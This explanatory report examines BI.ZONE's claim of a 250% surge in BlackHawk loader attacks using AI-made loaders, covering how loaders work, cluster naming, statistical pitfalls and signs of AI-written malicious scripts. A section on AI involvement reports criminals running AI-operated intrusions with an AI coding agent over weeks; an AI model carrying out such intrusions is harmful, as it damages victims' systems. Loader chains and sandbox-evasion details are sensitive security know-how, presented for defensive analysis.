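# BI.ZONE's report of a surge in attacks using AI-generated malware loaders

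## What is a malware loader, and what does it mean for AI to have made one?

A malware loader is a small malicious program that brings another malicious program onto a computer and starts it. The second program, called the payload, does what the attacker is after, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. In 2026 the Russian security company BI.ZONE said that attacks using a loader named BlackHawk had risen by 250% in February and early March, and that the attackers had delivered and launched these attacks through loaders made with generative AI. The security industry uses terms rather loosely both when it counts attacks and when it says who, or what, wrote the code.

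Security sources define "loader" differently. Krebs on Security (2024), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, treats "dropper" and "loader" as slang for the same thing, a tiny program that secretly installs malware. The security firm SOCRadar's glossary distinguishes a dropper, which carries the payload inside itself, from a downloader, which fetches it from a server, and uses "loader" as a broader word that can cover both. This section uses the broader sense.

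### Why attackers keep the loader and the payload apart

Most attackers send a small first program to fetch or install the payload, rather than sending the payload directly, for practical reasons. *Part 1*, a set of lecture notes from Rutgers University, explains that malware in several simple parts is harder to detect, and that its makers can update one part or tailor it to a target without changing the rest. SOCRadar adds that a small first stage gives analysts little to collect early on. It also lets the attacker inspect the infected machine before using an expensive payload on it, and change the payload later without breaking in again. Once the payload is running, the first program is no longer needed and either becomes inactive or deletes itself, as Riehle notes in *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers*.

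The split also makes it possible to buy and sell loaders. IBM's security researchers have tracked one, QuirkyLoader, since November 2024, and Alfonso's *IBM X-Force Threat Analysis* lists seven well-known malware families that it has delivered. You therefore can't tell much about the harm an attack will do from the name of its loader, because the same loader can deliver a password stealer to one company and a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely, to another.

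In May 2024 an international police operation called Endgame targeted loaders such as IcedID, Smokeloader and Trickbot. A second round a year later took down more than 300 servers and led to arrest warrants for 20 people. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, says in *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* that these programs are at the start of the attack chain, so disrupting them hurts every criminal business further along it.

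A typical attack begins with a phishing email that poses as ordinary business mail and carries an attachment or a link. When the recipient opens the file, which looks like a document, the loader starts. It unpacks the payload or downloads it from a command-and-control server, which attackers use to send instructions and files to infected machines. The loader then runs the payload, which lets the attacker steal data or send commands to the machine.

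### Fluffy Wolf and the $120 loader

BI.ZONE's *Thrifty and nifty* (June 2026) describes a campaign that shows the whole sequence. It reports that a group the company calls Fluffy Wolf sent phishing emails from March to May 2026 to Russian organisations in construction, consulting, manufacturing, engineering, retail and e-commerce. The senders posed as business partners or contractors and asked the recipient to look at documents about "outstanding debts" (payment details, claims, demands for settlement), which an accounts department can hardly leave unopened.

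Some of the emails had a malicious archive attached. Others linked to a page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where the recipient downloaded the archive. A link to a site that programmers use every day looks harmless to recipients, and BI.ZONE says the attackers also used these links to get past email filters and network controls.

The archives held a mixture of loaders, including one that nobody had described before, called PowerLoader. Alexander Antipov of the Russian news site SecurityLab explains in *Цена взлома российского бизнеса упала до $20. Как работает новый PowerLoader* (2026) that PowerLoader contacts the command-and-control server, receives a script, and downloads another tool, PureCrypter, as an intermediate step before the final malware. Chains like this are common enough that "the loader" can be ambiguous, because a single attack may contain several loaders written by different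 people.

The campaign had three payloads. PureLogs steals data from browsers, mail programs and other applications. PureRAT is a remote access trojan. In these attacks it came with an add-on that let the operator see the victim's desktop and control the keyboard and mouse, which was new to attacks on Russian organisations. Pay2Key is ransomware. In one case Antipov describes, it showed the user an error message while it kept encrypting files in the background, and it left instructions in Russian, English and Spanish. PureRAT started after the encryption finished.

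Fluffy Wolf bought these tools on underground markets. BI.ZONE lists a year of PureCrypter at $449, PureLogs at $1,250 and PureRAT at $1,499, and thinks PowerLoader cost the group about $120, which brings the total to about $3,300. Antipov's prices fit the PowerLoader estimate, at $100 for a build and $20 for a rebuild. His headline claim that the price of hacking a Russian business has fallen to $20 is based only on the rebuild fee. BI.ZONE compares the group's total spending with an average ransom demand of $193,000 in 2025 and speaks of hundreds of thousands in profit. This is generous, because victims may not pay what is demanded.

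PowerLoader is a different loader from BlackHawk, and BI.ZONE's account of the campaign does not mention AI. The campaign is relevant here because the group kept largely the same payloads but replaced its loader, which it could do for little money. Antipov observes that the novelty lay in a more elaborate delivery.

### Wolves, Werewolves and Hyenas

"Fluffy Wolf" is BI.ZONE's label. Analysts seldom know who is behind an attack, so they work with activity clusters: sets of attacks that they group together because the attacks appear to share an operator. The evidence is usually a matter of common tools, servers, targets and habits. BI.ZONE tracks more than 100 such clusters. The animal in the name gives the presumed motive, and BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2025* (2025), the company's annual survey, sets out the key:

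| Name | Presumed motive |
|---|---|
| Wolf | Financial gain |
| Werewolf | Espionage |
| Hyena | Hacktivism, meaning attacks for a political or ideological cause |

The scheme began with two animals, Werewolves for state-sponsored groups and Wolves for everybody else. BI.ZONE's *A striking resemblance* records the addition of Hyenas, when the cluster Twelfth Wolf became Twelfth Hyena. Google also uses two-word names, in which the second word stands for motivation, attribution or type of activity. Different companies' names do not correspond exactly. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, definitions of North Korean groups overlap heavily, and some researchers report all of that country's state-sponsored activity under the single name Lazarus Group.

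Separating one cluster from another takes judgement. Twelfth Hyena and Gambling Hyena both attacked government bodies, used ransomware from the same builder and the same data-destroying program, and announced their victims on Telegram in a similar style. BI.ZONE suspects they share members or an organiser, but it treats them as separate clusters because it has too little data. That caution seems right, because the ransomware builder had been publicly available since September 2022 and the source code of the destructive program was on GitHub, so two unconnected groups could have used the same tools.

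Motives are even harder to determine. In August 2026, BI.ZONE's *Hacktivists turn to other clusters to enhance attacks* (2026) described Insolent Hyena as a hacktivist cluster that obtained access to its victims from other attackers. Two months later, BI.ZONE had reclassified it as a Werewolf, its label for espionage clusters. CNews reported in *Кибершпионаж вместо хактивизма* (2026) that further observation had found none of the usual signs of hacktivism, such as the use of programs that destroy or encrypt data.

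Relabelling of this kind can change published statistics. In May, BI.ZONE's *Espionage surges to 42% of all attacks in Q1 2026* (2026) put espionage at 42% for the first quarter. In November, the Russian technology site CNews, citing BI.ZONE, gave a figure of 46% for the same quarter in *Киберпреступники переключились с хактивизма на шпионаж* (2026). The article doesn't explain the difference. Reclassifying a busy cluster as espionage would raise the figure, but late reports of attacks could also do so.

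### Three kinds of AI involvement

AI-generated malware is malicious code that a generative AI model wrote, wholly or largely. The term describes only who wrote the code, so a person may still have picked the victim, sent the email and run the intrusion by hand. One example is Slopoly, which IBM's researchers found in a ransomware attack in early 2026. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes it as "likely AI-generated", since analysts usually have to infer authorship from the code.

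An AI-assisted attack is one in which AI helped with any step, such as writing code or polishing the grammar of a phishing message. In an AI-operated attack, a model chooses or issues commands while the intrusion is under way. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reported that criminals had begun carrying out AI-operated attacks, with several operations relying on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in campaigns that lasted many weeks.

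AI-assisted is the widest of these categories and contains the other two. Every attack with AI-generated malware is also AI-assisted, but most ways of assisting an attack leave no AI-written code on the victim's machine. A model can also write a loader without taking part in the attack, or conduct an intrusion with tools that people wrote. BI.ZONE says it saw a loader made with generative AI in the BlackHawk attacks. That loader is AI-generated malware if the model wrote most of the code, but "made with" could also describe a loader written by a programmer who asked a chatbot to fix a bug.

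Headlines tend to blur these categories, and one from BI.ZONE is an example. On 12 March 2026 the company published *Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies*, about scripts that its analysts had found on a hacktivist cluster's server and judged to be obviously the work of AI. Under the headline, BI.ZONE calls this rare and says that less than 1% of attacks on Russian companies in 2025 were AI-assisted. That figure may cover more than the AI-written scripts in the headline. If BI.ZONE counts any use of AI as assistance, the figure is only an upper limit on the share of those attacks that used AI-generated malware, and the true share could be much smaller.

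In June, BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) reported that AI-assisted targeted attacks had grown by 93% in 2025 and then threefold in early 2026. Better phishing letters could account for this growth without any new malicious code, so the figures don't show that AI-written malware tripled, as a reader who remembers the March headline might assume.

The same June publication says that full automation of cyberattacks is "not yet attainable", which seems to contradict what Check Point Research had reported a month earlier, unless "full" means that no human takes part. The subtitle of *Хакеры посадили ИИ за терминал* (Antipov, 2026), an October article on SecurityLab, describes partial automation, in which a human chooses the victim and AI does the dirty work. The article says that at least nine groups already use AI against Russian organisations.

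Malware can also include AI as a feature. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Dolphin X Stealer Employs AI Profiling to Prioritize Targets* describes a data-stealing program on sale with an "AI Profiler", which ranks infected users by how valuable they look, based on their applications and browsing. An attack with Dolphin X is AI-assisted because AI helps to sort the victims, but the profiler is not evidence of whether a person or a model wrote the program.

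### A language model as a decoy

The case that fits none of the three definitions is from March 2025. Silent Werewolf, which BI.ZONE classes as an espionage cluster, ran two phishing campaigns that month with new loaders. The first began on 11 March and targeted Russian organisations, including some in the nuclear and aircraft industries. The second began a week later and targeted Moldova and, BI.ZONE presumes, Russia. According to BI.ZONE's *Thousand-faced spy* (2025), the attackers tried to compromise about 80 organisations. Some targets received the malware disguised as cybersecurity recommendations.

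The loader contacted its command-and-control server for the payload in the usual way. If the user appeared to be inside a target organisation, the server sent the malicious program. If the loader ran in a country or company of no interest to the attackers, or ran a second time, it downloaded a harmless file instead. Many organisations run suspicious files again in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, to see how they behave. In these sandboxes, the attack seemed to end with a harmless download.

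BI.ZONE's *Malware or LLM?*, the technical account of the campaigns, identifies the harmless download as Llama 2, a language model that Meta made publicly available. Llama 2 was a dummy, a legitimate download delivered in place of the payload. According to BI.ZONE, the model generated no text and gave no commands, and BI.ZONE does not suggest that AI wrote the loaders. A list of "AI attacks" compiled by searching incident reports for the names of language models would still include this case.

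The trick also worked on BI.ZONE. Its analysts could take the loaders apart, but by the time they investigated, the attackers had dismantled part of their infrastructure and the payload was gone. Based on earlier Silent Werewolf campaigns, the company thinks the payload was probably XDigo, a data stealer the group made itself.

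## What did BI.ZONE report about BlackHawk?

About a dozen searches in Russian and English found neither BI.ZONE's original statement about BlackHawk nor any news story that names the loader. Two of the searches targeted the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a database of press reports about harm involving AI. The only available information is the short claim that attacks delivered and launched through loaders made with generative AI rose 250% in February and early March 2026.

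BI.ZONE may still have published it. Nobody checked the company's Russian-language site directly, and the news results went back only to June 2026, about three months after the attacks. BI.ZONE's English news page has no item about BlackHawk, but it lists only eight headlines.

The BlackHawk claim is so short that it may have begun as a comment to a journalist, in which case there may never have been a technical report behind it. The Russian press often runs BI.ZONE's figures as brief items. For example, www1.ru's *News Articles* from February 2025 includes a 50% increase in the average ransom demand and a 220% rise in AI-driven reconnaissance attacks on Russian websites.

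### What is missing

The searches found no date for the statement and no name for the person at BI.ZONE who made it. They also found nothing on the targets, the phishing lures, the payload, the operators or the AI model.

BI.ZONE gave much less detail about BlackHawk than about the Fluffy Wolf campaign, for which it reported the months, the industries and the pretext of the emails. Another security company could use those details to look for the Fluffy Wolf campaign in its own records. For BlackHawk, it would have only BI.ZONE's name for the program, and it may well use a different one. BI.ZONE describes two similarly named programs, BlackReaperRAT and Blackout Locker, in a separate case, but neither is BlackHawk.

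### Did AI write BlackHawk, or the loaders that delivered it?

It is unclear from the claim whether BlackHawk and the "loaders made with generative AI" are the same thing. If they are, a model wrote BlackHawk, and the plural presumably refers to its versions. Otherwise, the attackers used other, AI-made loaders to install and run BlackHawk on the victim's machine, and BlackHawk then delivered the payload. Such chains are common, as with Fluffy Wolf's PowerLoader.

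The wording favours the second reading. If AI had written BlackHawk, saying so would have been simpler than saying that the attacks were "delivered and launched through" AI-made loaders. This is weak evidence, though, because the only wording available is a paraphrase, probably of a Russian original, and a summary or translation can easily make it unclear which loader did what.

If a model wrote BlackHawk, a single developer could have used AI to make it and then sold it to many attackers who never used AI themselves. The 250% figure would then measure how fast one AI-generated product spread.

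On the second reading, BlackHawk could be an ordinary program that a person wrote years ago. AI would have been used to make the outer loader, and the attackers or their suppliers might generate a new one for each campaign. The 250% figure would still refer to attacks with BlackHawk, but the number involving AI-generated malware would depend on whether all of those attacks used an AI-made loader or only some.

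Analysts could probably settle the question with samples from a few of the attacks. They could see whether BlackHawk arrived first or something else delivered it, and then check each program for signs of AI authorship.

### What BI.ZONE can see and what it sells

BI.ZONE is well placed to notice a new loader in Russia. Its *Threat Zone 2024* (2024), an earlier edition of its annual survey, covers Russia and other countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The survey combines statistics from the company's products and services with the work of three teams, which study attackers, detect and respond to attacks, and investigate break-ins.

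BI.ZONE also offers Compromise Assessment, a service that looks for intruders already hidden in an organisation's systems. The company says spies are behind more than 60% of the covert intrusions this service detects. For its June research on criminal uses of AI, BI.ZONE analysed over 7,400 posts on underground sites and found at least seven forums with threads on AI-powered attacks.

A Western company with few Russian customers would see much less of this. If attackers used BlackHawk mainly in Russia, the lack of reports from Western companies would be weak evidence against BI.ZONE's claim. It is harder to say how well BI.ZONE's records represent Russia as a whole, since the searches found no page that names its customers. They also found none that names its owners.

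BI.ZONE has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against the attacks it counts. Reports that attackers are using AI also help sell AI products to defenders, and BI.ZONE sells one called Cubi, a generative AI assistant for security teams that it advertises as making incident response "up to 40%" faster.

That interest doesn't make the BlackHawk figure false, and BI.ZONE also publishes findings that are less useful for sales. In its Forbidden Hyena report on 12 March, just after the reported surge, BI.ZONE called the use of AI to develop attack tools a "rare occurrence".

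This statement and the BlackHawk claim can both be true, because the figure behind "rare" is for 2025. But "rare" was a strange word to choose that week if BI.ZONE's analysts had already linked AI-made loaders to a surge in BlackHawk attacks. They may have made the link later, or the number of BlackHawk attacks may have been small.

### Other reports from the same months

No other company or agency appears to have described BlackHawk, at least under that name. Other Russian sources reported a sharp increase in malware at about the same time, and one blamed AI.

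The closest match in time is www1.ru's *Malware Attacks in Russia Increased 7.7 Times* (2026), published on 23 March. It reports 7,778 complaints about the spread of malware on the Russian internet between 1 January and 10 March, 7.7 times as many as in the same period of 2025. Unnamed experts partly attribute the growth to attackers' use of AI, but say that neural networks do not replace people or produce ready-made attacks. The article does not mention BI.ZONE or BlackHawk, and it gives no count of cases where anyone found AI-written code.

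February had 2,718 complaints, 3.6 times as many as January, so January had about 755. That leaves roughly 4,300 for the first ten days of March, far more than in all of February. Either complaints rose sharply in those ten days or the figures don't all count the same thing.

Positive Technologies, another Russian security company, counted malicious programs rather than complaints. It found 1,174 in attacks on Russian companies in the first four months of 2026, up from 66 a year earlier, according to TASS's *Number of malware programs targeting Russian companies rises to 1,174* (2026). The monthly count rose from 115 in January to 247 in February and 413 in March, then dipped to 399 in April.

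Positive Technologies linked these programs to 11 hacker groups, including PhaseShifters and PhantomCore. Its figures make a rise in February and March more believable, but they don't confirm that BlackHawk was part of it or that AI caused it. A count of distinct programs would rise if attackers used a model to generate new versions of a loader, but also if they used conventional tools for obfuscation, which scrambles code to make it hard to recognise.

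## What does a 250% rise show?

A rise of 250% means the new number is 3.5 times the old one, because the increase is added to the original 100%. A rise *to* 250% of the old number would make it 2.5 times as large. Journalists and translators sometimes confuse the two, so a second-hand figure could mean either. An older BI.ZONE statistic suggests 3.5. In February 2025, www1.ru reported the company's finding that reconnaissance attacks, in which attackers probe a website for weak points, had risen by 220%, from 6.8% to 22%. Since 22 is about 3.2 times 6.8, the 220% was an increase on top of the original figure.

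If BI.ZONE used the same convention for BlackHawk, there were 3.5 times as many attacks in February and early March as in the period it compared them with. How much that means depends on the number of attacks, which is missing from the claim. This table uses invented counts, and every row is a rise of 250%:

| Attacks before | Attacks after | Chance of so large a rise if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
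| 2 | 7 | about 9% |
| 4 | 14 | about 1.5% |
| 400 | 1,400 | practically zero |

The figures in the last column come from treating each attack as a coin toss. If attackers used BlackHawk at the same rate in two equally long periods, and each attack happened independently of the others, any given attack would be equally likely to fall in either period. The chance of finding at least seven of nine attacks in the later period would then equal the chance of getting at least seven heads in nine tosses. Of the 512 possible sequences of nine tosses, 46 have seven or more heads, so the chance is 9%. The same calculation for at least 14 of 18 attacks gives 1.5%. Counting equally lopsided falls as well as rises doubles these chances to 18% and 3%.

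A 9% chance matters more if someone picked the loader because its numbers had gone up. A security company follows many malicious programs, and the one it mentions to a journalist is likely to have had a striking increase. Among 50 loaders with nine attacks each and no real change, four or five would show a rise of 250% or more by luck.

### One mailing, hundreds of attacks

The coin-tossing argument fails if attacks are not independent, and phishing attacks usually aren't. An attacker can send the same email to hundreds of companies in a morning. According to BI.ZONE, the two Silent Werewolf campaigns of March 2025 targeted about 80 organisations, so an analyst could count them as two attacks or about 80.

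This weakens the evidence from even the large numbers in the table. Suppose that each mailing reaches 200 organisations. The 400 attacks in the earlier period then came from two mailings, and the 1,400 in the later period came from seven. Two and seven are the counts in the top row, so the chance of seeing this rise with no real change is 9%, as it is there. The 1,800 attacks provide little more evidence than nine independent attacks would, because attackers made only nine separate decisions to send something.

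A single cluster of attackers can also change a national total. BI.ZONE's *Clubfoot Wolf launches massive offensive on Russian businesses* describes a large phishing campaign that one cluster ran in May and June 2026. The campaign mainly targeted wholesalers of chemical products, but it also hit companies in retail, farming, transport and healthcare. A count of attacked companies in those two months would have jumped in several industries at once because of that one cluster.

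### What BI.ZONE would have to add

To interpret the 250%, a reader would need:

- the baseline period;
- the number of attacks in each period;
- what BI.ZONE counts as one attack;
- any changes in its customers or detection rules between the two periods.

The meaning of the figure could depend heavily on the baseline. If BI.ZONE compared February and the first ten days of March with January, it compared 38 days with 31, and the rise per day was about 186%. January is also unusual in Russia because much of the country is on holiday for the first part of the month, so few accountants are at work to open fake invoices. Positive Technologies' monthly count of malicious programs rose by 259% between January and March. If January was the baseline, BlackHawk may have grown no faster than other malware.

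Comparing the figures with the same weeks of 2025 would remove the holiday effect. But if BlackHawk hardly existed then, the baseline would be close to zero, and a handful of attacks would produce a very large percentage increase.

The growth rate depends just as much on what counts as an attack. Bevza's *ИИ в кибератаках* (2026), an article in the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, gives figures from Solar, another Russian security company, for the first half of 2026. Solar's monitoring centre detected 742,000 suspected incidents, 40% more than a year earlier. Confirmed incidents rose 17%, to just over 17,000. Solar could therefore report a rise of either 40% or 17%, depending on whether it counted suspected or confirmed incidents.

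BI.ZONE could likewise be counting anything between a security event and a compromised company network as an "attack". According to its *Threat Zone 2025*, one team processes more than 250,000 security events every second, while its incident responders deal with hundreds of compromised networks.

Some of the company's statistics come from telemetry, the records it collects from its customers' systems and its own sensors. If BI.ZONE signs up a large customer in February, it will record more attacks that month even if attackers do nothing new. Dividing the count by the number of customers would roughly correct for this.

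Detection rules are a bigger worry with a newly named program. Suppose analysts first identify BlackHawk at the end of January and write a rule to detect it. They then log each new copy they find as BlackHawk, while the copies from December stay in the records as unidentified loaders. The BlackHawk count rises sharply, though attackers may be sending no more copies than before. Analysts can avoid this by running the new rule over their old records, if they kept them.

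SkyDNS monitors requests to the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. In *Как меняется ландшафт DNS-угроз*, the company cautions that more suspicious requests do not always mean more attacks, and that changes in its detection methods affect the numbers.

In August, Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, covered another loader campaign with much better figures, which specified the unit (victims), the countries and the source of the data. Kaspersky's telemetry showed about 260 victims in Russia, about 20 in Belarus and isolated cases in Germany, Serbia and Hong Kong. The true total may be higher, because Kaspersky can count only the machines its telemetry covers.

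### Fast growth and a small share

BI.ZONE put the share of AI-assisted attacks in 2025 at under 1%. This may seem hard to reconcile with the growth it reported in June for AI-assisted *targeted* attacks, which was 93% in 2025, followed by a "threefold increase" in early 2026. That phrase could mean three or four times as many, but the Russian wording that CNews carried on 5 June, "в три раза", means that the number tripled, a rise of 200%.

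A tiny share and very fast growth are compatible. The next table again uses invented counts. It assumes 10,000 attacks a year, puts the AI-assisted share for 2025 at the 1% ceiling and applies BI.ZONE's growth rates:

| Year | All attacks | AI-assisted attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 | 52 | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 2026, if the faster pace lasts | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

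In this example, AI-assisted attacks rise by nearly 480%, yet 97 of every 100 attacks still involve no AI. The example is rough because BI.ZONE's growth rates cover only targeted attacks, while its 1% figure covers all attacks on Russian companies, and the company gives no counts for either.

A hundred AI-assisted attacks a year is about eight a month, across every loader, script and phishing letter in which analysts noticed AI. One loader would account for a few at most. If BI.ZONE classed the earlier BlackHawk attacks as AI-assisted, the real counts behind the 250% rise may be closer to 2 and 7 than to 400 and 1,400. This guess would be wrong if BI.ZONE records far more than 10,000 attacks a year or counts every recipient of a mailing separately.

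The 220% that www1.ru reported was growth in the *share* of reconnaissance among attacks on Russian websites, but the headline described it as a rise in the *number* of such attacks, caused by AI. The number may not have risen. If 68 of 1,000 attacks are reconnaissance, the share is 6.8%. If other kinds of attack then become rarer and the total drops to 309, the same 68 make up 22%. BI.ZONE's experts attribute the growth to easily available AI tools. That may be right, but the two percentages don't show how many of the attackers used such tools.

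### Complaints and samples

The surge in Russian malware complaints in early 2026 gives BI.ZONE's report only limited support, even though it happened in the same weeks, because the number of complaints also depends on who chooses to report. Several people can complain about one malicious site, and an organisation that starts reporting more diligently will raise the total. www1.ru, which credits the newspaper Izvestia, ran the figures under a headline about malware *attacks*.

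The numbers may originally come from the body that coordinates Russia's national internet domains, .RU and .РФ, though this is unconfirmed. That body counts the abuse reports that designated organisations send to domain name registrars. CNews said in October that the number of these reports had risen by almost a third.

If the complaints belong to this series, the surge was short. ComNews's *Фишинг занимает самую большую долю среди угроз в интернете* (2026) reports that phishing made up 59.8% of the reports in the first nine months of 2026, or 29,600. That leaves about 19,900 for everything else, including malware. Since 7,778 malware complaints had been made by 10 March, at most 12,100 could have followed in the rest of the nine months, or about 59 a day, compared with around 430 a day in the first ten days of March. This looks more like a few large campaigns, or a batch of late reports,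 than a lasting change in how criminals make malware.

The complaints are very weak evidence about AI. The experts who blamed AI also blamed a growing number of vulnerabilities, especially in corporate networks, and www1.ru gives no figures that would separate the two causes.

Positive Technologies counts samples, meaning distinct malicious files. One attack can involve several samples, and an attacker can send the same sample to hundreds of companies. CNews' *Positive Technologies* (2026) reports that the company found 839 samples from 17 hacker groups in the second quarter of 2026, up 88% from 447 a year earlier.

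The second-quarter total was only 4% higher than the previous quarter's. CISOCLUB's *Хакерские группы усилили фишинг и скрытность атак* gives 808 samples from 11 groups for the first quarter, in what appears to be the same series. All of the increase came from the group Rare Werewolf, which went from 179 samples to 224. The other groups' combined total fell slightly, from 629 to 615, even though the count now covered six more groups.

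The baseline from a year earlier is also odd. In the spring, Positive Technologies had announced an almost eighteenfold rise from only 66 samples. If both comparisons use the same series, the company found those 66 between January and April 2025 and 447 between April and June. Either hacker groups became far more active in spring 2025 or Positive Technologies got much better at finding their files. Analysts sorted the samples by group, and the totals don't show whether a person or a model wrote the code.

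### Figures that mention AI

The American security company CrowdStrike released its annual threat report on 24 February 2026, in the middle of the reported BlackHawk surge. A news summary, *AI driven cyberattacks accelerate as breakout times shrink*, lists an 89% yearly rise in "AI-enabled cyberattacks" among the report's findings. This is close to BI.ZONE's 93% for 2025, but the two figures don't necessarily confirm each other, because BI.ZONE's is for targeted attacks and CrowdStrike has different customers and its own definitions.

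"AI-enabled" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the attack or the attacker. If CrowdStrike counted all operations by groups known to use AI, its total includes attacks in which they used none. The total would then rise whenever one of those groups carried out more attacks, or whenever CrowdStrike learned that another group used AI. Even if AI helped with every attack, that wouldn't show that it caused the increase, because some of the attackers might have done the same thing without it.

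Any count of AI-generated malware depends on analysts recognizing it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) warns that the finished program does not always show that AI helped make it. BI.ZONE's "below 1%" may therefore be too low, and some of the later growth may be due to analysts having learned what to look for.

Other sources give larger percentages than CrowdStrike's. OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), an entry in the AI Incidents Monitor, cites the security company Flashpoint as reporting a "1,500% surge in AI-enabled cybercrime". That would be 16 times as much, but the figure is hard to use because the summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, gives neither a starting number nor a unit.

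Estimates of AI's share differ even more than estimates of its growth, mostly because they are shares of different things. Kaspersky found that 28% of industrial companies worldwide faced AI-assisted attacks in 2025, according to CNews' *28% промышленных компаний в мире в 2025 г. подвергались кибератакам* (2026). That is a share of companies, while BI.ZONE's figure of less than 1% is a share of attacks, so they could both be right. For example, a company that faced 40 attacks in a year, each with a 0.8% chance of involving AI, would have about a 27% chance of facing at least one AI-assisted attack.

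Bitdefender, another security company, surveyed organisations, and 59.2% of respondents reported AI-driven social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away) in the past 12 months, according to OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026). Respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was behind a message, and people can easily mistake a well-written phishing email for a chatbot's work.

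For successful break-ins, Bevza cites IBM's finding that AI was involved in one in four malicious breaches, 56% more than a year before. That puts the earlier share at about 16% (25% divided by 1.56). In September 2026, ComNews reported 16% as the current worldwide share of successful breaches involving AI, which may well be IBM's earlier figure.

Anthropic can see what people ask its models to do, so it does not have to infer AI involvement from finished code, as BI.ZONE presumably did with the BlackHawk loaders. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, some of whose users were developing malware. But Anthropic sees only the abuse that it catches on its own models, and the number of banned accounts does not measure the number of attacks, because one account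 holder could have attacked fifty companies and another could have been banned before attacking any.

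## How can analysts tell that AI wrote a piece of malware?

Analysts who suspect that a model wrote a loader usually have only the loader, so they judge by how the code looks. Occasionally they get stronger evidence, such as the developer's files, a log of the attacker's prompts to a model, or information from the company that runs the model. The table ranks these four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

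| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the code | The code resembles what models write | Whether a tidy programmer wrote it or copied it |
| Files left by the developer | How the developer planned and built this program, sometimes with dates | How much a person wrote or changed by hand |
| Prompt logs | What the attacker asked for and what the model did | Whether the attacker used the result |
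| The AI provider's records | The same, with no need for the attacker to leave a log behind | Work done with other companies' models |

The order is only a rule of thumb. For example, a loader's planning documents are better evidence about that loader than a log of the attacker asking a model for help with something else.

### The scripts on Forbidden Hyena's server

BI.ZONE's best documented example comes from Forbidden Hyena, a hacktivist cluster that the company first noticed in early 2025. The cluster attacks Russian government agencies and organisations in healthcare, energy, engineering, retail and utilities. BI.ZONE's *Forbidden Hyena adopts BlackReaperRAT in AI‑powered campaigns* gives a technical account of the cluster's activity in December 2025 and January 2026.

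The attackers sent out archives containing a small loader. The loader opened a decoy document, downloaded a remote access trojan called BlackReaperRAT and deleted itself. BlackReaperRAT, which was new to BI.ZONE's researchers, reads its commands from the description of a Telegram channel and can copy itself to USB drives. The attackers aimed to encrypt the victim's systems and demand a ransom, using a version of the Blackout Locker ransomware that they had renamed Milkyway.

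The code that BI.ZONE attributes to AI was on a command-and-control server where the cluster kept its tools. It does not include the loader, BlackReaperRAT or the ransomware. In its March announcement, BI.ZONE described three scripts from the server. One kept the attackers' access to an infected machine open, another installed AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-control program, and the third downloaded and launched Sliver, a tool that security testers also use. Scripts are short programs stored as readable text, so the analysts could see exactly what the author had typed or pasted.

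They cited four signs of AI authorship:

- debug strings, which are messages that tell a programmer what the program is doing;
- numerous detailed comments;
- readable variable names;
- no obfuscation.

Careful programmers also write comments and choose readable names, and an attacker can copy a well-commented script from a system administrator's manual. BI.ZONE's argument is stronger if the scripts are compared with those of other attackers, who typically obscure the code they write themselves. But the lack of obfuscation is still weak evidence, because the analysts found these scripts in the attackers' own storage, where the attackers had less reason to obscure them.

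BI.ZONE's announcement calls the scripts "obviously" AI-generated, but the company is less certain in its technical account, which describes individual files as "presumably generated using an LLM" (a large language model). Those files include the scripts for access and AnyDesk, a script that installs programming tools, and a reverse shell, a program that connects an infected machine to the attackers so they can run commands on it.

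The reverse shell is a compiled program, meaning software has translated its source code into instructions for the processor. Compilation removes comments, so at least one of the four signs can't apply to it. BI.ZONE doesn't explain how it reached its verdict on that file.

The title "AI-powered campaigns" therefore overstates AI's role in attacks where it seems to have supplied a few supporting tools. Oleg Skulkin, the head of BI.ZONE Threat Intelligence, concluded from the same scripts that the AI available to attackers is "quite standard and primitive". The scripts don't support that conclusion either, because they show only what one group asked for, and a group that wants AnyDesk installed doesn't need anything sophisticated.

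### A "FULLY FIXED" script and a sceptical analyst

The security company Huntress found more signs in a script from an intrusion on 3 June 2026. The attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran the script to map Active Directory, the Windows system that keeps track of an organisation's users and computers. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a tool that criminals often use to steal data. Huntress rebuilt the whole script from Windows logs.

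Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* calls the script "undeniably AI-generated" and gives these reasons:

- Its title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker kept pasting errors back into a chatbot until it produced a version that ran.
- It contained an example server name that the attacker had never replaced with a real one.
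- It tried five ways of finding the network's main server, where a person would probably have picked one or two.
- It printed its progress in several colours and produced a polished web page summarising the stolen information, for which a thief has little use.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* repeated the verdict after Huntress published its analysis on 8 July. The title is the most persuasive of these signs. Huntress considers the leftover server name the most glaring, but an analyst at another company says human malware writers have long done much the same thing.

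In November, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, vice president of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. Asked what has stayed the same over five years, Kaye mentions example code from the internet that still has its placeholder names. Attackers used to copy such code by hand, and now a model may find it for them. A placeholder suggests that the attacker didn't write the code but doesn't reveal where it came from.

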